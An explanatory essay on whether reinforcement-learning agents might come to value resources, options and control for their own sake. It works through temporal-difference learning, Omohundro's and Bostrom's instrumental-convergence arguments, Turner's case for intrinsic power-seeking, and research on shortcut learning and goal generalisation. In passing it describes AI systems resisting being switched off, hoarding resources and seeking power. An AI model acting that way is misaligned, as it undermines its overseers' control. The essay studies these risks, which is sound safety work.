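# Why learned agents may come to value resources, options and control for their own sake

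## What is claimed about learned value, resources and options?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Many such agents also learn to estimate the value of each situation, meaning how much reward is likely to follow from it. Money, fuel, a choice of routes and control over what happens next all improve an agent's prospects in many situations. Some AI safety researchers suspect that an agent with experience of many tasks will come to value such things in general, and will keep seeking them even where they are of no use to it. If so, an agent could end up hoarding resources or holding on to control although nobody ever rewarded it for doing either. The idea is contested. It also predates computers, since moralists have long criticized misers for valuing money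 for its own sake.

For example, an agent might move through a maze that contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives a reward of 1. Nothing else is rewarded, including picking up keys. Researchers have trained agents in a very similar game. A key is a resource, something the agent can hold now and use later. A junction from which the agent can reach several chests gives it open options, meaning courses of action that are still available. The dispute is over what the agent does about keys and junctions once no chests are left to open.

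### Reward, return and value

An agent receives rewards one step at a time, but a sensible choice has to account for later rewards too. The return from a situation is the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is called the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a chest worth 1 when opened now is worth 0.9 if opened one step later and 0.81 if opened two steps later.

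The value function gives the expected return from each situation, which depends on how the agent behaves. A key is worth much more to an agent that walks straight to the nearest chest than to one that wanders aimlessly. On-policy value, the expected return if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, can therefore differ from optimal value, the expected return if it acts perfectly from now on.

The agent knows neither at the start, and has to learn an estimate from experience. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as

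V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way. The learning rate η sets how much of the correction the agent makes at once. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected and its estimate after one more step of experience.

Suppose the agent starts beside a key, picks it up, takes one step to the chest, opens it, and then starts over. All estimates begin at zero, and η is 1, so each update applies the full correction.

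| | Beside the key, hands empty | Holding the key, one step from the chest | Holding the key, at the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the situation at the chest gains value, because only there does a reward arrive. On the second run, the agent reaches a situation it already rates at 1, so the value of the situation before it rises to 0.9. On the third run, the value spreads back to the place where the key lies. Murphy tabulates the same progression for a corridor of three states. Real systems use a much smaller learning rate, so value spreads backwards slowly. With η at 0.1, the first run raises the estimate at the chest to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19 and gives the situation before it only 0.009. Value still spreads backwards, so holding a key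 acquires a positive value even though the reward for holding one remains zero.

So far each situation has had its own entry in a table, which quickly becomes impractical. A maze of 100 squares with ten keys and ten chests, each present or gone, has up to about 100 million possible situations, and the agent will never see most of them. *Predecessor Features* (2022), a paper on how learners assign credit to past events, notes that a value function can be a table, a linear function of input features, or a non-linear function. The last two are forms of function approximation, in which the agent computes values from quantities shared across situations. A feature is a property of a situation that the learner represents and can attach value to, such as "holds a key" or "a chest is in sight". In the linear case, the estimated value is a weighted sum of the features that are present.

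When an agent opens a chest, a table-based learner corrects one entry, while a linear learner changes the weight on every feature then present. If the outcome beats the linear agent's estimate by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each of those weights rises by 0.1 (counting each feature as 1 when present and 0 when not). One of those features is "holds a key", so the estimate rises for every situation in which the agent holds a key, including situations it has never visited and rooms with no chest in them. Murphy reports that temporal-difference learning in a table converges on the correct values under suitable conditions, so a table's entry for "key in hand, no chests left" would settle at zero once the agent had been there often enough. Non-linear approximation, which neural networks use, has no such guarantee, and the estimates can even diverge.

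### Means, ends and goals that converge

Something has instrumental value for an agent if the agent wants it for what it leads to, and intrinsic value if the agent wants it whether or not it leads to anything. Under the chest game's reward, keys have only instrumental value. The number 0.9 does not show whether the trained agent also values them only instrumentally, because an agent that wants keys for the sake of chests and an agent that likes having keys will both walk to the key as long as there are chests to open. The two agents behave differently only when a resource is unusable, meaning that it cannot improve the return in the present situation, such as an eleventh key when there were ten chests. The claim cannot be stated without the distinction between means and ends, though some critics doubt that the distinction matters much in practice.

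Most of the safety literature on resources concerns their instrumental value. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) points out that the robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

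The standard form of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

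Repeated usefulness does not seem to be enough to turn a means into an end. People file tax returns every year and avoid trouble by doing so, but as far as anyone can tell, they do not grow fond of filing.

### Money as the old example

John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people want money for itself, and their desire to possess it can keep growing while the desires it was supposed to serve are "falling off". Mill explained this by association. Money has so regularly accompanied getting what one wants that people come to want the money itself. He thought the same of power and fame, but these also bring some immediate pleasure of their own, so money is the clearer example of a means that people learn to value for itself.

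Mill explains how the wanting could move from end to means. Why it should settle on money, of all the things that people use as means, is clearer in Schopenhauer. Food is good only for the hungry, Arthur Schopenhauer, in *The Wisdom of Life*, wrote, medicine for the sick and fur for the winter; money alone is "an abstract satisfaction of all" needs. He found it natural, even inevitable, that people love a thing that can turn into whatever they happen to want next. Put together, the two passages contain most of the modern argument: value spreads backwards by association, and it gathers on whatever goes with success most broadly. The kinship with temporal-difference learning is fairly direct, too. A classic model of animal conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is the update above with γ at zero, as Murphy notes. (With γ at zero nothing would travel back from the chest to the key. It takes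 the discounted estimate of the next situation to do that.)

Neither man offers evidence that would satisfy a psychologist. Mill explicitly appeals to self-observation and the observation of others. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore complained that the passage on money contradicts Mill's own doctrine that people desire only pleasure. That is a serious problem for Mill's ethics, but the observation about misers could be true even if Moore is right.

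The miser and the chest agent differ, however, in whether possession brings a reward. Mill answers the charge of contradiction by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness, because the miser takes pleasure in merely possessing it. In reinforcement learning terms, that pleasure is a recurring reward. The chest agent gets no reward from a useless key. Suppose it values holding a key in an empty room at 0.8, and it stays there. Each step brings a reward of 0 and leads to another situation it values at 0.8, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.08, and the update lowers the estimate. Further training in empty rooms would gradually remove the attachment. An agent that never trained in empty rooms, or whose training has ended, would keep it.

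Mill also allowed that people may keep doing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it, even though they first did it for a reason. Similarly, an agent that picks up useless keys could be overrating them, or it could just have learned to pick up any key it sees.

### The argument for intrinsic power-seeking

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has put the modern case most explicitly. By power he means roughly what the examples above suggest, such as money, computing capacity and the ability to keep running. His argument has six premises:

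1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. The process of setting them up will reinforce, and generalise, behaviour that gets tasks done reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI, again and again, for actions that sought power.
6. The circuits that training strengthens in this way probably favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

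Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In another version he writes only of "a decent chance".

The first five premises describe a history of reinforcement, and they are fairly safe assumptions for agents that do business or manage computing budgets. Nearly all the doubt about the argument concerns the sixth. Turner supports it by arguing that an agent that acquires computing power to finish a job takes the same actions and earns the same reward as one that acquires it because it likes having it, so training may strengthen either motive. That is correct, but it shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Showing that it is likely would also require a reason why learning would produce a general preference for computing power more readily than a preference for it as a means of finishing the job.

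The sixth premise also conflates the question of whether the power is for the AI or its user with the question of whether the AI wants power as an end. An AI could gather power for itself purely as a means to some goal of its own, which would make it self-serving without valuing power intrinsically. The chest game has no user, so only the second question applies.

On Turner's account, an agent can seek power without a grand plan. His mild example is an agent that habitually reserves a little more computing capacity than an experiment requires, "just in case". No single decision looks suspicious, and the tendency shows up only as a statistical bias. He predicts that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that in unfamiliar settings they will seek power without appearing to follow a larger scheme. He concedes that both predictions are vague.

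*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario about the next few years of AI development, considers the related hypothesis that an advanced AI might adopt convergent instrumental goals as final ones. The usefulness of learning would then give rise to curiosity, and the usefulness of resources to a drive to accumulate them. Kokotajlo records the objection that such goals are rather specific, given everything else that correlates with reward in training. In the chest game, reward also correlates with approaching chests, with moving at all, and perhaps with being in a corner of the maze where chests are common, so it is unclear why the agent would come to value keys in particular. Three forecasters put the chance that such goals, or other stand-ins for reward, would feature prominently at 50, 80 and 50 percent. These figures cover a much wider class of goals than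 acquiring resources and concern an imagined system, so they only record the opinions of people who work on such questions.

### Four steps, and what convergence leaves out

Turner's argument is about reinforced circuits and would apply even to an agent that never estimated value. The version that relies on learned value is more specific and easier to check. It requires four things to be true.

1. The agent represents the feature. An agent that sees only coloured pixels has no ready-made quantity for "holds a key", still less for "has many routes open", and must form one before value can attach to it.
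2. Value collects on the feature. The learner has to credit "holds a key" in general, when it could have credited the narrower "holds a key while a chest remains", which predicts reward better.
3. The agent acts on that value. In many systems one component, the critic, estimates value during training while another, the actor, chooses the actions, so an inflated estimate need not show in behaviour.
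4. The agent does so where the feature is useless. It goes out of its way for the eleventh key.

Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a network may represent keys well but value them only when they are next to chests.

Instrumental convergence does not explain why an agent would take an eleventh key it has no use for. Bostrom, a proponent of the thesis, sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek cognitive enhancements that don't help it achieve its goals. He notes that in the usual formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

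*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that acts on a world made up of separate regions. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and it chooses the feasible strategy that leads to the final state it values most. In this model, extra resources never make the agent worse off, because they can only add to its available actions. But they have positive value only if the best strategy includes an action that requires them.

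If anything, the two theses lead to different expectations. Bostrom expects agents to recognise their instrumental reasons better as they become more intelligent, and an agent that recognises its reasons for fetching keys will also recognise when those reasons no longer apply. The claim about intrinsic value concerns imperfect learning, in which an agent keeps using an approximation that worked well in training in situations where it is wrong. Greater intelligence might correct this error, but it might also entrench it if the agent already pursues keys for their own sake by then.

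Picking up a useless resource does not by itself show that an agent values it for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that useless resources have no value to their agent, but the agent need not avoid them. If the eleventh key lies in its path and taking it does not reduce its return, taking it and leaving it are equally good, so an agent that values keys only as a means may do either. If the key requires a detour, the two choices are no longer equal. With γ at 0.9, one extra step on the way to the last chest reduces the return from 0.81 to 0.729, so an agent that wanted only chests would not make the detour.

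Outside a toy environment, it is also hard to guarantee that a resource is useless. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and was not completely certain. This would look like hoarding to an outsider, but the agent would have an instrumental reason for all of it. A fair test therefore needs a key that takes effort to fetch and is certain to open nothing.

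## How does value settle on a feature that many tasks share?

Suppose an agent has learned nine games, and in each of them a key opens something worth 1. The agent may have learned that keys are valuable in general, or it may have learned separately that they are valuable in each of the nine games. Both fit its experience equally well, and they lead to different predictions only in a tenth game. Which one it learns depends on its learning method, and for a linear learner we can work out the answer exactly.

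### A model with K tasks

An agent trains on K tasks. In each task, holding a certain resource gives a return of 1 and lacking it gives 0. The agent has one shared feature, "has resource", with weight w, and one narrow feature for each task, "has resource in task k", with weight w_k. When the agent holds the resource in task k, both features are present and the estimated value is w + w_k. When it lacks the resource, no feature is present and the estimate is 0, which is correct.

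The agent therefore gets everything right as long as w + w_k = 1 in every task. This gives K equations for K + 1 weights, so there are many solutions. A shared weight of 1 with narrow weights of 0 works, and so does a shared weight of 0 with narrow weights of 1. A shared weight of 5 with narrow weights of −4 also works, but the agent would then value the resource at 5 in a new task.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and this settles which solution the agent reaches. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) explains that in linear regression with enough weights to fit the data perfectly, gradient descent arrives at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If all the weights start at zero, this is the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Every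 narrow weight has to equal 1 − w, so the sum is

w² + K(1 − w)²

and it is smallest when w = K/(K + 1). Each narrow weight is then 1/(K + 1).

Each update raises the weights of all the features present by the same amount, as in the chest game. The shared weight therefore grows during every task, while the narrow weight of task k grows only during task k. With K = 9, the shared weight ends at 0.9 and each narrow weight at 0.1. The agent has no narrow weight for a tenth task, so it values the resource there at 0.9, whether or not the resource is useful there.

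This estimate is reasonable. An agent that had needed a key in each of nine buildings would expect to need one in the tenth. The estimate is a mistake only if the agent could have noticed that the tenth building has no locks.

The returns need not be equal. If task k returns y_k, the shared weight becomes the sum of the returns divided by K + 1. Eight tasks that return 1 and one that returns 10 give a shared weight of 18/10, or 1.8, so a single high-return task makes the agent overrate the resource in any new task that returns 1.

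### Adding tasks where the resource is worthless

Now let the agent also train on M tasks in which holding the resource gives a return of 0. The shared weight and the narrow weight must cancel in each of these, and the smallest-norm fit has

w = K/(K + M + 1)

With nine tasks of each kind, the shared weight is 9/19, or 0.47. As the number of tasks grows, it approaches K/(K + M), the fraction of tasks in which the resource was useful. In the training tasks where the resource was worthless, the agent values it at exactly 0, because a narrow weight of −0.47 cancels the shared one. Someone who tested the agent only on familiar tasks would therefore find nothing wrong. In an unfamiliar task, the agent cannot tell which kind it is in, and 0.47 is about the right guess for the resource's value.

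Overvaluation in the sense that matters for the argument requires an agent that can tell. So add a second shared feature, "resource is usable here", which is present when the agent holds a resource that can improve its return. (Whether a trained network would represent such a thing is a separate matter.) Call its weight u. The useful tasks now require w + u + w_k = 1, and the smallest-norm fit has

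w = K/(K(M + 2) + M + 1), with u = (M + 1)w

If training never contained an unusable resource, M is 0 and both weights equal K/(2K + 1). "Has resource" and "resource is usable here" always appeared together, so each gets half the credit. After nine useful tasks, the agent values a resource in a new task at 0.47 even when it can see that the resource is unusable. If training also contained nine tasks in which the resource was unusable, w falls to 9/109, or 0.08, while a usable resource in a new task is still valued at 0.91.

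| Training tasks | Can the agent tell what is usable? | Value of a useless resource in a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 9 useful | No | 0.90 |
| 9 useful, 9 worthless | No | 0.47 |
| 9 useful | Yes | 0.47 |
| 9 useful, 9 worthless | Yes | 0.08 |

The value 0.47 appears twice in the table, for different reasons. For an agent that cannot tell which resources are usable, it is a fair guess. The other agent can tell, but it never met a useless resource in training, so it had no chance to learn what that information means. Training it on more useful tasks does not help, because as K grows without limit, w approaches 1/(M + 2), which is one half when M is 0. Adding even a few worthless tasks makes a large difference. With K = 9, one worthless task lowers the value of an unusable resource from 0.47 to 0.31, and three lower it to 0.18.

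In this model, the agent values a feature in contexts where it is not useful mainly because training left those contexts out. This is a more modest claim than saying that repeated usefulness turns a means into an end, but the problem could still arise often, because people rarely design training tasks around things that are of no use.

### Do real networks divide the credit like this?

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) is the closest published analysis. It covers kernel models, which have fixed features and learn only how to weight them. Under certain conditions, these models approximate very wide neural networks. Each input consists of components, as a situation might consist of a resource and a task. The paper proves that the model's output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components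 in the input that also appeared in training.

One of their tasks is to add two numbers after seeing only some of the pairs. The model learns the pairs it has seen perfectly but underestimates all new ones by the same factor,

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values for which training included every pairing, and S measures how strongly the model represents single numbers rather than pairs. If the model represents no pairs, S is 0.5 and m is 1. When S is 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 3. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortfall a memorization leak, because credit that belonged to the numbers has gone to particular pairs. It corresponds to the 0.1 that each narrow feature takes in the K-task model. Three types of image-recognition network, trained on pictures of digits or objects, showed the same compression, which mostly weakened with broader training, as the formula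 predicts.

Making a network deeper can keep value from settling on a shared feature. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as a random network of a common type gets deeper, its representation comes to consist only of full combinations of features, so it behaves like a lookup table. Such a learner would attach value only to the exact combinations that had earned it reward.

In another of their tasks, which is closer to the problem of usability, a context signal determines which of two features decides the right answer, much as the presence of a chest determines whether a key is useful. The hardest version omitted every training example in which the first feature pointed to category 2 and the second to category 1, so context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models relied on that shortcut and memorised the remaining examples, and the deep networks did worse than chance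 on the omitted examples. When training left out fewer combinations, the same networks did better than chance. This fits the difference between M = 0 and M = 9, since learning a condition requires examples in which the condition changes the answer.

### Simplicity bias

The K-task model assumes that all features are equally easy to use, but deep networks tend to favour simple ones, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form, in which networks rely entirely on the simplest of several equally predictive features. If "has resource" is simpler than a list of nine narrow features, such a network would give it a weight of 1 instead of 0.9.

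Theory offers one reason to expect this. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) cites a result by Chizat and Bach on networks with a single hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Such networks tend toward solutions with a small sum of absolute weights, roughly speaking, where the K-task model minimised the sum of squares. If the K-task model minimises absolute weights, the shared feature takes all the credit as soon as there are two useful tasks. But the same change makes the agent quicker to learn exceptions. Once it has the feature "resource is usable here", a single worthless task in training is enough to move all the credit to that feature and leave "has resource" with none. Without any worthless task, the two features tie, and either could end up with everything. (The result concerns features that a network forms for itself,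 so it carries over only loosely.)

Networks tend to favour features that are easy to extract from the input, which are not quite the same as simple features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction availability, and distinguish it from how reliably a feature predicts the answer. They built artificial data with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut feature that was less reliable but stronger in the input. When the difference in strength was large enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, even when it was right only 85 percent of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. An image-recognition network also favoured the less reliable of two coloured objects when that object took up four times as much of the picture.

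Linear models in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues were nearly unbiased, but feature strength does matter in the K-task model. This is probably because those experiments supplied thousands of examples, while the K tasks are too few to determine the model's weights. If the "has resource" feature has strength a and the narrow features have strength 1, the shared feature carries a fraction Ka²/(Ka² + 1) of the value. For nine tasks, that fraction is 0.97 when a is 2 and 0.5 when a is one third.

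Having a resource is probably a more available feature than the resource's usefulness. A game might display the agent's keys in a row at the edge of the screen, where they are easy to detect, but whether a key is usable depends on how many chests remain and whether the agent can reach them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it correlates with the right answer. In a training run where 99 keys out of 100 open something, "has key" would be easy to detect and would almost always give the right answer.

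### Gradient starvation

A strong feature can also prevent a network from learning a weaker one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. The paper trained a network to tell dogs from cats, using pictures in which the dogs were made brighter and the cats darker. The network learned to use brightness, which kept it from learning all the other features.

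Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define the phenomenon in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks under cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and the training examples couple them. It happens because an example stops contributing to learning once the network classifies it confidently. In their illustration, two classes of points form curved shapes on a plane. When a slight shift makes it just possible to separate the classes with a straight line, the network uses the horizontal direction and ignores the vertical one. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs changed this, but longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not.

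Starvation is a reason to expect that a network will not learn on its own whether a resource is usable. If "has resource" already accounts for the return in every training task, no error remains to give weight to "resource is usable here". But this holds only while "has resource" predicts the return correctly. If an agent finds a useless key and expects a return of 0.9, the error is large and produces a strong update. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) supports this reading. Its networks kept using complex features when the simple ones predicted the answer only for certain subgroups. The paper compares this result to a decision tree with several levels, whereas extreme simplicity bias would produce a tree with one level.

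### Sharing between tasks

So far the shared feature has been there from the start, but networks build their own features, and training on many tasks affects which ones. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse this in networks that must translate inputs of several types into outputs of several types. Each pairing of an input type with an output type is a task. The network can solve each task through a separate pathway or send several tasks through a shared one.

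A common pathway learns faster because more tasks contribute to its updates. With ten input types, each trained with four output types, 40 tasks update the common middle layer, while only four update the weights for any one input type. Saxe and colleagues describe learning as a race between pathways that the most widely shared pathway tends to win. In their simulations it won reliably once training covered about 40 percent of the pairings, and the network could then handle pairings it had never seen. Networks trained on transformed images, with 1,600 tasks in one experiment and 10,000 in another, had much the same threshold. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different model, in which early layers favour features that as many tasks as possible can share, and regularisation penalises single-task features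 more heavily.

The race depends on small initial weights. With large ones, the networks of Saxe and colleagues still mastered their training tasks, but they formed separate representations for each input type and failed on new pairings. So I think we can't draw a general rule about deep networks without knowing whether a given agent started with small or large weights.

Two features of the experiment also favour sharing. Every task required the same underlying translation, so a common pathway never gave a wrong answer. And the researchers set the gates that determine which pathway is active, whereas a network that has to work out when a resource is usable must learn something like a gate. Saxe and colleagues leave the learning of gates to future work.

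### Reasons for value to stay where it was earned

Tasks often need different resources, which lowers the weight of any feature as broad as "has power". Suppose there are three resources, such as keys, fuel and rope, and nine tasks, in each of which exactly one resource is useful. Of the 27 ways to hold one resource in one task, nine give a reward of 1 and 18 give nothing. The formula for worthless tasks then gives the feature "has some resource" a weight of 9/28, or 0.32. The feature is also present in all 27 cases, so it doesn't help predict which of them give a reward. Money that could buy any of the three resources would be useful in all nine tasks and would keep its weight of 0.9. The mechanism should therefore attach value readily to things that are useful almost everywhere, as Schopenhauer thought money was, and only weakly to an abstract category that includes keys, fuel and rope.

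More data should help a network learn when a resource is useful. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The total length of a description is the length of the rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors on each of N examples. A simple rule gives the shorter description until N exceeds the complex rule's extra length divided by the bits the complex rule saves per example. For example, if a rule about which keys are usable takes 500 more bits than "keys are good" and saves 0.05 bits per example, it gives the shorter description after 10,000 examples. If useless keys are rarer, the rule saves less per example and needs more examples. If they never occur, "keys are good" gives the shorter description however much data there is.

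Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order it predicts. With more data, they first switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. Still more data could make them rely on the watermarks, which were highly predictive. Each watermark was specific to one source of pictures, so a network had to memorise them one by one. An agent that changed in the same way would learn what a resource is worth in each particular task, and would have less reason to value it in general.

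Larger networks also help. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained value networks of up to a billion parameters on benchmarks totalling 283 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. Each network received a learned code for its current task. Small networks learn poorly when different tasks push the same weights in opposite directions, and Nauman and colleagues found that such conflicts became less frequent as the networks grew. They also rescaled each task's rewards, which would remove the distortion from the one task with a reward of 10.

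These networks can evidently assign different values to similar situations in different tasks, at least if their input identifies the task. They also learned new tasks faster than networks that started from scratch, so they carried something over. Nauman and colleagues measured performance but not which features the value estimates depended on, so what carried over could be knowledge of how a robot's legs move, a general tendency to value staying upright, or both.

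Another reason is specific to value learning. The K-task model fits returns directly, while temporal-difference learning adjusts each estimate toward another estimate. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) found in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that temporal-difference learning easily leads to networks that generalise too little, whereas supervised learning seems to have the opposite effect.

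In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) divide the error in a table of values into components that change slowly from one moment to the next and components that change abruptly. With γ at 0.9, temporal-difference learning removes the most abrupt component 19 times as fast as a constant one. A network trained this way has to fit the abrupt components of the value function first, which discourages it from generalising smoothly. The value of holding a key is presumably one of the slow components, since an agent may carry a key for many steps.

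Lyle and colleagues then measured how much an update in one situation changes the estimates in others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, value networks came to update almost like lookup tables. In a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic with a separate network was the most table-like early in training, and the actors were the least. This counts against the idea that value spreads easily, but it applies more to the critic than to the actor, and the actor's behaviour may not match the critic's estimates. A fresh network trained to copy the finished policy also did better on new levels in several games, so later stages of training may restore some of the generalisation that temporal-difference learning suppressed.

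### An experiment on what agents come to value

Few experiments have traced how an agent's training history determines which features it later pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young later added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298 agents.

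Once the agents were trained, Brown and Young put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, including a new colour and two new shapes, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted which object the agent would favour in the remaining quarter with 89.73 percent accuracy, leaving out near-ties.

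That figure shows that each agent had a fairly consistent ranking, but not that anyone could have predicted the ranking from the agent's training. To test this, Brown and Young built a model that takes only the sequence of training goals and simulates how the value of each colour and shape would develop. With 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted the direction of preference with 87.71 percent accuracy when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and 79.03 percent when it compared only the two objects. A version that used only the last training goal reached 77.28 and 71.69 percent. The model also did well on two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage agents.

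Three of their findings bear on shared features. When the two training goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second goal. The new feature of the second goal then gained much less value than it would have without the overlap. Features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value through the second stage, although they no longer led to reward. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went after blue things and diamonds.

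The K-task model produces all three effects. Suppose all features are equally strong and an agent trains on a red diamond until it values that object at 1. Red and diamond each get 0.5. The agent then trains on a red cross, which starts at 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross split the missing 0.5 equally, so red rises to 0.75 and cross reaches only 0.25, half of what it would have gained alone. Diamond stays at 0.5. Brown and Young show that their model works in essentially this way, except that features differ in strength. Shapes generally counted for more than colours. Crosses counted for the most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, counted for the least.

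The same arithmetic suggests that the order of tasks could matter a good deal to how much an agent values resources. An agent that learns nine tasks where the resource is useful, one after another and without returning to earlier ones, gives "has resource" a weight of 0.998, compared with 0.9 if it learns them together. If it then meets tasks where the resource is worthless, and has no feature for usability, each one halves the weight. But if it meets those tasks first, it learns nothing from them, because it already values the resource at 0 and makes no error. Brown and Young found effects of order when two goals shared a feature. The effects were fairly small overall, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted almost as well, but none of their agents went through more than two stages.

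Agents trained on more features also went after more kinds of object, though most objects still did not attract them. Some of their preferences must have been for particular combinations of colour and shape, because scores fitted to whole objects matched the agents' choices better than any sum of a colour score and a shape score could.

All the agents used the same algorithm and network design, and Brown and Young trained each of them only once. The more serious limit here is that the features were colours and shapes, not resources. Reaching a red cross earned the reward directly, and no agent ever had to pick something up to use it later. The experiment is good evidence that a shared feature can gain value in one task and keep it after the task ends, but in no case could the agent see that an object had stopped being useful for anything else.

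## Would a trained network represent resources and options at all?

The K-task model was given a feature called "has resource", and in Brown and Young's mazes the colours and shapes were visible in the image. Most networks have to form such features themselves before training can attach value to them, and it is not enough for the input to contain the information. The number of routes through a maze can be worked out from a picture of it, but no single pixel gets brighter as that number rises.

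### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general reason to expect different learners to form the same features. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. Under this hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same ones.

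One of his examples is a gas in a box. Collisions amplify even the smallest uncertainty about the molecules until their original positions are useless for prediction. The total energy, number of molecules and volume do not change, so anyone predicting how the gas will affect its surroundings has to use those. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* makes a similar point about a gear. An observer can learn the gear's rotation speed from any of many patches of its metal, and then use it to predict how the other patches will move.

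Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, separated in space or time, and let Λ be a summary. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once an observer knows the summary, one part reveals nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty. Either part alone settles the summary.

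Temperature meets both conditions for two chunks of gas in equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a variable that meets the mediation condition. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of the other agent's variable. The result is robust to small errors in the conditions, but natural latents do not always exist.

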